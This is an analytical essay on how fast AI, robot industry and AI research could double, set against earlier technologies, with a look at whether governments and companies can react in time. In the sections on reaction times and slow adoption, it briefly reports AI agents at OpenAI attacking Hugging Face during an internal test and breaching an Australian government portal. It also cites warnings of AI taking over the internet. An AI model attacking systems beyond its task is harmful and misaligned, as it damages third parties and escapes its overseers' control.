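Training runs may not always take three months. If training becomes ten times as efficient, developers can train an equally capable system in nine days instead of 90. Eth and Davidson considered a sequence of AI systems that each speed up the training of the next, which would directly shorten the time between generations. But developers have to choose between training an equally good system sooner and training a better one in the same time. Cutting a 90-day run to one day takes a 90-fold gain in efficiency, or about six and a half doublings, without making the new system any better. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far faster training and repeated post-training can go.

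Starting training runs more often would not solve the problem. A company could begin a three-month run every month and release a better system each month. But if the system released in January discovers a better training method, the first system trained with that method won't be ready until April.

A single large jump doesn't require a short doubling time, however. Suppose a three-month training run produces a system 1,000 times as capable as its predecessor. The average doubling time is nine days, but outsiders would go from the old system to the new one overnight, without seeing the ten doublings in between. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would leave society with no chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability. This seems to be the best reason not to take comfort from long generation times. Ord also thinks a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, since it would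 bring a decade of progress every year.

### Robots and factories that copy themselves

Once robots can do all physical work, factories could build more robots and factories without waiting for human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this industry would take about a year to double at first. American manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half the value of its buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of two years, though better management by AI could shorten it.

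One check starts with a $100,000 robot that works day and night and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build their own factories, and building those in weeks would be very expensive. These costs raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human planning and design lower it to about one year.

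Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar answer using much more detailed data. The data are US government records of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and Binder uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such a system can expand. With 2017 production methods and robots in place of workers, the American economy could double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

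An economy growing this fast would mostly make machinery, materials and energy, so these doubling times are not forecasts for world output as economists measure it. The economy would also need time to shift from its present mix of industries. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because there are still so few robots and so few machine tools to build more of them.

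According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production doubles about every three years on average, but production of humanoid robots doubles every six months. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Human workers and ordinary factories supply the parts, so the robots are not yet copying themselves. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement, currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. At the present pace, manufacturers would reach that limit in about two and a half years.

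Experience should make robots cheaper to build. Judging from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, the doubling time falls to one month after 11 doublings, which take about four and a half years. The next 19 doublings together take less than five months. Those 30 doublings would take the number of robots from 100,000 to the 100 trillion that they think Earth's energy could support.

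Their extrapolation to that limit gives final doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fall. The last figure is absurd, which is a good reason not to extend these cost trends so far. They put more weight on animals, and suggest days or weeks as the limit because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Even this may be too optimistic, because a self-copying industry has to make every machine and material it uses, while a fly doesn't have to produce its own food.

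Construction delays become more important as growth gets faster. Binder's longer analysis, *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, includes a simple model in which machines produce κ times their own value in new machines each year, but the new machines start working only after a delay *L*. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

$$g = \kappa e^{-gL}$$

| Value of new machines per year, relative to existing ones | Doubling time with no delay | With a six-month delay |
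|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 1.5 months |

Making machines 100 times as productive shortens the doubling time 100-fold if new machines can be used immediately, but only about eightfold if there is a delay. Robots working around the clock could reduce many delays, but concrete would still need time to harden, and a new chip plant would still need time before most of its chips worked. Assuming the best existing or historical production methods, the analysis estimates that the economy's shortest doubling time is four to eight months. Some of the best methods are old. For example, a 1947 steel mill needed more workers but less machinery than a modern one, which would be an advantage because robots would make labour cheap.

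More advanced technology could shorten doubling times further. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* calculates how quickly a power system could produce the energy needed to build a copy of itself. A silicon solar panel takes about a year today, partly because manufacturers build it to last for decades. A much thinner system designed to last one year, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, could take about ten days. After allowing for the factories that make the equipment and for delays in moving materials, the power system could double in roughly ten days to a month.

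This is a limit for energy alone, and it relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at large scale. Robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains and might take longer to copy. Algae can double within hours, but they can't generate electricity or carry it across a continent. Biological growth rates show that fast copying is physically possible, but not that a whole industrial economy could grow as fast.

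### From hours to years

Some measures of AI can double very quickly even when the AI improves at a steady pace. Suppose an AI fails at 16% of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks it completes per failure roughly doubles after eight months, then again after four more, then two, then one. A month later it is infinite, because the AI no longer fails at any of those tasks. Ord points out that METR's time horizons behave somewhat like this, so even an infinite time horizon would not mean infinite intelligence.

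The table leaves out such measurement effects. It gives the shortest doubling times that seem plausible on present evidence, assuming AI can do the work involved.

| Doubling time | What could double this fast | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or less | The number of running copies of an existing AI | Available chips |
| Hours to days | AI efficiency through better scaffolds and post-training | These gains probably run out after a few doublings |
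| Weeks | Solar power equipment based on advanced technology | Energy for construction and delays in supply |
| Weeks to months | General AI ability | Training time, unless each round brings a very large gain |
| Months to two years | The output of a fully automated industrial economy | Construction and the cost of machinery |
| Several years | The number of chip plants at first, and total production during the change to full automation | Building plants and making the first robots |

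Hanson's forecast of a world economy that doubles in about a month is therefore hard to rule out on physical grounds, but for it to come true, nearly every important industry would have to copy itself as quickly as the hypothetical solar equipment. Even with the fairly rapid learning in Davidson and Hadshar's example, industry would need more than four years of slower doublings before it could double in a month.

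## How fast AI is improving now, beside earlier technologies and the economy

Most measures of AI now double within a year, while world output takes more than two decades to double. The table's first estimates of how fast METR's time horizons double are METR's own, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the later figure of roughly four months. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power companies use and own. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, using a Census Bureau survey, put the share of American firms that use AI at 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier.

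| What doubles | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes half the time | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | METR |
| Same | Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold | METR |
| Same | As of June 2026 | About 4 months | 8-fold | Anthropic |
| Compute used to train leading language models | Since 2020 | About 5 months | 5-fold | Epoch AI |
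| World's AI computing capacity | Since 2022 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2024 estimate | About 8 months | 3-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |
| OpenAI's revenue | 2024 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold | Sherwood News |
| Share of US firms using AI | Eight months to mid-2026 | About 28 months | 35% | Minneapolis Fed |
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | Since the 1970s | About 24 months | 41% | – |
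| World output | Recent decades | About 23 years | 3% | – |

The estimates for task length vary partly because they cover different years. METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, but 131 days if the trend line started in 2023. Those rates mean 17-fold and sevenfold growth in a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* used the same update to estimate roughly tenfold growth a year, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It expected this because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which they can't keep doing once that share is large.

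Training compute can't keep growing at its recent rate for long either. If chips improve at the pace of Moore's law, a fivefold increase in compute each year requires companies to use about 3.5 times as much chip time each year. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would spend about $150 billion on one in four years. The share of firms using AI can double only about twice more before it includes every firm.

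### How METR measures task length

METR gives AI systems over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it has also paid skilled professionals to do the same work, and it uses their average successful time as the length of the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts how often the AI succeeds on tasks of each length, which in simplified form is

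$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* measures how sharply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The AI has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/*k*).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. When the AI succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and sometimes succeeds at the rest. The professionals who were timed were new to each task, so METR compares their times to those of a new employee or contractor. Someone who already knew the code would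 often be faster.

METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The faster doublings since then could be the start of superexponential growth or a change to a faster exponential rate. The data so far can't show which.

### Why long horizons are unreliable

METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the AI often fails, and the best systems had begun to complete nearly everything in the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the test has few very long tasks, and that METR has more often had to estimate how long these take instead of timing people doing them. She reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence range of 5.3 to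 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, growing from the bottom of that range to the top takes more than a year.

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that wouldn't change how quickly the horizons double. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The check can't rule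 out an error that grows with task length. If better programmers tended to attempt the harder tasks, for example, their fast times would make those tasks look too short, and horizons would have grown faster than METR measured.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that AI remains weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of them useful.

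### Task lengths in real work

Success rates are much lower on the work AI companies give their systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often AI agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the midpoints of these two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months, not much more slowly than on METR's test. But *k* fell from 1 to 0.66, so the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones. Their success also depended heavily on the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs,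 but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

A curve through two points is crude, and estimating a horizon in minutes from tasks that take hours is a long extrapolation. However, Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and one of about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's test and general AI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

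Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He is right about the present gap, but if horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by only about 20 months. His claim that the gap has been widening is more important, because it would mean that horizons for real work also take longer to double. This seems to be true at 80% reliability but much less so at 50%. Reliability of 50% may be good enough for research in which people can easily check the results, but unsupervised work requires much higher reliability.

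Epoch AI's own tests also suggest a gap between benchmark scores and useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Which measures have a doubling time

To say whether AI is improving faster, one needs a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists for AI ability. A doubling time also requires a meaningful zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

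Whether AI improved more on long or short tasks can depend on whether we compare success rates or failure rates. In OpenAI's results, the success rate rose 2.7-fold on four- to eight-hour tasks between March and October, and doubled on the shorter tasks. But failures fell by 25% on the longer tasks and by 30% on the shorter ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaningful zero either. Epoch AI set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The best score has recently risen in a straight line, by about 15 points a year. A rise from 150 to 165 is 10% growth, but if Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same progress would be 30% growth. Because the growth rate depends on where the zero is set, the index has no meaningful doubling time.

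Yet this straight line can fit exponential growth in task length. Naam notes that, among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

Chess ratings work similarly. A player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to score 10^(*d*/400) times as many points as the opponent does. If a chess program gains 50 rating points a year, roughly the pace of computer chess for several decades, its rating grows linearly, but its expected ratio of points won to points lost against an unchanging opponent grows exponentially, doubling every 2.4 years. It is equally correct to describe this progress as linear or exponential.

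Economic models of AI research mostly avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, which has a natural zero and a clear meaning, instead of ability. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. But Ord points out that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

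Task length has a natural zero, so its doubling time is meaningful, but it has no fixed relationship to economic value. Suppose people's work consists of tasks that take anywhere from one minute to 2,000 hours, about a working year, and that each doubling of length accounts for the same share of total working time. About 17 doublings separate the shortest tasks from the longest. If AI can do every task up to its horizon, each doubling of the horizon adds about 6% of all work. The horizon grows eightfold in a year, but the share of work that AI can do rises by only about 18 percentage points.

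A doubling time of four months is about one-seventieth of the 23 years world output takes to double, but AI is not adding to output 70 times faster than the rest of the economy. In the example, exponential growth in task length produces only a steady rise in the share of work AI can do, and output would rise less than that share if the tasks AI can't do held it back.

### Whether AI sped up in 2026

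Public measures of AI ability show little or no acceleration in 2026. According to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This 17% difference is small enough to come from the choice of models or dates. METR's time-horizon measurements can't show whether progress has accelerated, because the best systems reached the limit of its test early in the year.

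The best evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on access to the company's private data from August to October 2026. Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times on well-defined tasks. If the index relates to task length in the same way as Epoch AI's index, a 1.9-fold speed-up would cut a seven-month doubling time to under four months.

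METR estimates that using AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure of that number. It is confident that faster growth in compute isn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. He also thinks much of Anthropic's progress came from catching up with its competitors, which would make the company's speed-up larger than the industry's.

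Outsiders can't easily resolve this disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. Including newer unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. But unreleased models appear in the data earlier than they would if METR waited for their release, so the comparison is fair only if METR dated older models the same way.

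This is better evidence than the productivity surveys from the same laboratories, and some acceleration at Anthropic now seems likely. But it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, since a one-time, lasting doubling of the pace would look the same after one year.

Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks rose quickly, but the company has published no comparable figures from before 2026, so we can't tell from them whether progress sped up. Use of its agents has grown even faster. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $1,500 worth of AI a day in September and $2,400 worth in October. At that rate, use would double in about six weeks. These figures measure how much work researchers give to AI rather than how much progress results.

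Revenue growth may also have sped up. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at close to $70 billion in late September 2026. If this is right, OpenAI's revenue doubled about every five months in 2026, compared with seven months the year before. But AI use by American firms rose by only four percentage points in eight months, and world output shows no acceleration.

### Steam, electricity and computing

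Earlier technologies also improved or spread much faster than the economy grew. A rough rule shows why this often had little effect on total growth:

$$\text{added growth} \approx \text{share of the economy} \times \text{rate of improvement}$$

A technology that accounts for 3% of the economy and improves by 25% a year adds about 0.75 percentage points to growth. AI companies still account for a far smaller share. Even revenue of $70 billion is about 0.06% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year.

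Steam power took about a century to have its full effect. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Nicholas Crafts (2004) estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, after engineers had developed efficient high-pressure engines. In an economy growing at 2% a year, an extra 0.4 points shortens the doubling time from 35 years to 29.

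Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of American factory power around 1900. By about 1920 they supplied more than half, so their share doubled roughly every six years. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electrification had no clear effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. At first, many factory owners just replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories around the work.

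Computing improved far more than either. Nordhaus (2007) estimated in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that performance had risen by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. That is 41 to 46 doublings, and if nearly all of them came after 1945, each took about a year and a half. Still, American output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year in the two decades before 1995. It then grew by nearly 3% a year until about 2004, partly because of computers, before slowing again. At 3% a year, output per hour takes 23 years to double, but the faster growth lasted less than ten years.

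Sudden technical jumps don't necessarily speed up the economy either. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for abrupt progress and found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of improvement at the earlier rate. The first atomic bombs, for example, brought thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram. They changed military power almost at once but had no comparable effect on economic growth. This supports Kokotajlo's argument that economic output can be a poor warning sign.

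### Whether one technology has sped up the whole economy

No single technology has clearly shortened the world economy's doubling time. In Christiano's list of doublings, that time fell from about 200 years in 1765 to about 20 in 1960, a change that involved steam, electricity, chemistry, medicine, better farming and much else. Steam came early, but on Crafts's figures it contributed little until growth had already accelerated.

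Individual countries have changed much faster by adopting many technologies at once. China's economy grew by close to 10% a year for about three decades after the 1978 reforms, doubling roughly every seven years. But as Yudkowsky noted, China could import existing knowledge, so its growth is weaker evidence of how quickly the most advanced economies could grow.

AI seems to be spreading faster than electricity did. Nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 22% of American firms use AI, while electric motors took about 18 years to supply 5% of factory power. This comparison overstates AI's lead, because a firm can count as a user even if AI does very little of its work. If AI's effect on productivity arrives four times as fast as electricity's did, it would become clear about ten years after ChatGPT's release, in the early 2030s.

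## Whether institutions can react in time

An institution's reaction time runs from the first sign of a change to the moment its response takes effect. Dividing it by AI's doubling time gives the number of doublings that take place in the meantime:

$$\text{doublings} = \frac{\text{reaction time}}{\text{doubling time}}$$

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in August 2026, 64 months later. If AI doubles every seven months, it doubles about 9 times in 64 months and grows about 560-fold. If it doubles every four months, it doubles 16 times and grows about 65,000-fold. If it doubles every week, it doubles over 270 times. World output, growing at 3% a year, rises by about 17% in the same time.

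METR's measurements fall between the first two cases. METR measured a time horizon of about nine seconds for GPT-3, the leading language model in April 2021. By spring 2026 the best system had reached at least 16 hours, which is nearly 13 doublings.

Counting doublings helps show how outdated a law's assumptions may have become. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act had no rules specifically for general-purpose models, and negotiators were still working out how to cover them when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

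The number of doublings doesn't measure how much harm to expect. An AI that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. It might go through ten doublings without gaining any seriously dangerous ability, then gain one during the eleventh. Harm also depends on who can use the system, what safeguards it has and how well potential victims have prepared. Even an AI that had stopped improving could do more damage as more people used it.

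The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. Chan and colleagues calculated that progress would become ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation, when AI does all AI research. If they are right, a government that starts a one-year legislative process on the day of full automation would finish after nearly four doublings. If it waited five months for clearer evidence, more than seven doublings would occur during the process.

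### How quickly OpenAI reacted in 2026

Companies can respond much faster than legislatures. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on July 20. In August, OpenAI learned of a June 18 breach of an Australian government portal and told the government on September 10.

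| Response | Time taken | Doublings at one per four months | At one per week | At one per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers, counted from the first proposal | 64 months | 16 | 278 | about 1,950 |
| Notice to the Australian government, counted from the breach | 84 days | 0.7 | 12 | 84 |
| OpenAI's identification of its agents, counted from the start of the attack | 9 days | 0.07 | 1.3 | 9 |

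During an incident, institutions have to react quickly compared with the incident itself, and AI's doubling time hardly matters. Nine days is a very small part of a four-month doubling, but the attack had been over for a week when OpenAI worked out who was responsible.

In the Australian case, OpenAI took six to eleven weeks to learn of the breach, then another ten days to six weeks to tell the government. A law requiring companies to report breaches within a day would have removed most of the second delay but none of the first, which only better monitoring could have shortened.

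### What each speed leaves time for

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how people could respond to each speed of takeoff. In a slow one, they could try several approaches in turn, train new experts, organise political campaigns and build new infrastructure. A moderate takeoff would leave time to apply existing laws and security systems, but probably not to create new ones. In a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late, so the outcome would depend on what they had prepared. At best, somebody might have time for a simple action planned in advance, which Bostrom compared to opening the briefcase a president uses to order a nuclear strike.

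Christiano's gradual takeoff would still be too fast for ordinary legislation, although people could learn from weaker systems before the most powerful ones arrived. If world output doubled in four years and then doubled again in one, it would quadruple in 60 months. A legislature that began work at the start and took as long as the EU did would get its enforcement powers four months too late to act within that period. Gradual takeoff would help mainly if the failures of weaker systems persuaded governments to act faster than usual.

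In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of technological progress happening in a decade, while people still think and deliberate at their usual speed. At ten times the historical pace, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours. They expect many hard decisions in quick succession about new weapons, the use of AI to entrench dictatorships, claims to resources in space and the moral status of digital minds.

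MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave some of these decisions until they have superintelligent advisers. But they argue that other decisions will come before the advisers do, or that whoever gains power early could stop anyone else from using such advice. This distinction is a good way to decide what needs attention now. Rules against one group seizing control of advanced AI have to exist before any group can do it, whereas a detailed legal code for digital minds can probably wait.

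If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson thinks possible, human governments would react far too slowly. A process as long as the EU's would last 64 doublings. But Hanson expects a machine economy to have institutions that run at machine speed. In *The Age of Em*, typical emulated minds think about a thousand times as fast as people, so they could do 64 months of work in about two days. They could regulate their own economy, though ordinary people would have little part in it. Hanson advises people to own shares, property or insurance before the change, because wages would collapse while investments grew with the economy. This advice works only if the machines keep respecting human property, which Yudkowsky would consider very unlikely.

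Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades, which would leave time for ordinary regulation. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend making society more resilient, for example by collecting reports of AI incidents and strengthening defences that work against many kinds of threat. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, partly because this would concentrate power and leave everyone else badly prepared if the restrictions failed.

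There is still plenty of evidence for slow adoption. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column from November 2026, contrasts AI's recent success in advanced mathematics with the author's bank, which still has no chatbot that can fix a problem with a funds transfer. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test at OpenAI, so the incident didn't depend on ordinary businesses adopting AI. Slow adoption gives governments time to deal with job losses but much less protection against accidents inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for resilience would help with such accidents even if their forecast is wrong.

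### Preparing before there is proof

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence of an intelligence explosion emerges. They recommend three priorities.

Governments could start by finding out what is happening inside AI companies, which use their best systems internally before releasing them. They could require regular reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how companies divide their research spending. They could also station independent auditors inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the safety organisation Apollo Research has also called for reports on how far companies have automated the research loop.

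Chan and colleagues' second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. A government could limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, or arrange with data centers to pause particular research projects in an emergency. Countries could negotiate a slowdown and develop ways to check that others were complying. A government could also misuse such powers to slow every company except the one it favoured.

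The third priority is to help society adapt. This includes emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict and loss of control over AI, along with better medical defences against biological attacks. It also includes legal limits on how governments use AI. Some of these safeguards take years to establish, so starting when dangerous systems arrive would be too late.

The hard part is choosing when to activate such plans. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take people several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. They warn that annual reviews will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. An agency that checked Anthropic every March, for example, would not have learned until March 2027 that largely autonomous research had risen from 1% to 26% by August 2026.

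Officials can plan before they agree on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling how likely it is.

Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and reinforcement learning. Generation time limits how short a doubling time can become, so a fall from three months to three weeks would be an important warning even if test scores were still rising at the usual rate. Ord also shows that returns measured over a limited period can't settle whether growth will explode, so a government that waits for proof may never get it in time.

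Much also depends on what the law allows while officials deliberate. AI progress continues during that time if a regulator has to act to stop a model, but the delay holds AI back if companies need permission before training or using one. Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment even if AI became technically able to sustain its own acceleration. Licensing would only work where a government had authority and could detect unlicensed training, and it would delay harmless and useful systems along with dangerous ones.

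### Calls to slow down

Governments could also gain time by slowing AI itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports his warning that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to lead a swarm that takes over the entire internet. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment, meaning how reliably AI does what its developers intend.

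His plan had three parts. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek similar cooperation with countries such as China. He wanted to start with voluntary action because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He had also complained about the slowness of political institutions in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

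OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, but the US government did not. The Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On September 29, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The US and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could shorten reaction times without slowing AI. An agreement to slow down would be much harder to reach. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks it could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

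On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI's self-improvement, and safety standards that become stricter as AI becomes more capable. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If AI doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay probably slowed the company's progress by less than that.

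The proposed speed limit is the measure most closely tied to growth rates. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. This would lengthen the generation time, the time one round of AI improving AI takes, which the table assumes is currently 90 days.

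| Gain per round | Doubling time now | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 30 days | 50 days | 60 days |
| 1,000-fold | 9 days | 15 days | 18 days |

The wait would at most halve the pace in this example, and it wouldn't stop a company from making a thousandfold jump in one round. The slowdown may be less valuable than the time to study each new system before it helps build its successor. A company could also evade a rule that covers only large improvements by dividing a large one into many small ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would lengthen a 90-day round by about 16%.

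A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which limits the pace of AI, their proposal would limit its ability. Enforcing it would require an agreed way to measure how much smarter than people an AI is, and none exists.

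Some critics want AI development to stop altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. A year is less than a fifth of the time the EU needed.

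Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because delay harms people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also believes that careful development can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this last claim without arguing for it. The objection also affects how much a slowdown is worth, because an extra year or two would help a great deal if researchers were close to solving the remaining safety problems, but not if they needed twenty years.

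### Faster institutions and faster defences

AI could also help institutions react more quickly. If it shortened every part of a government's response by the same factor as its own doubling time, the number of doublings during a response would stay the same. But AI can speed up some parts of a response much more than others.

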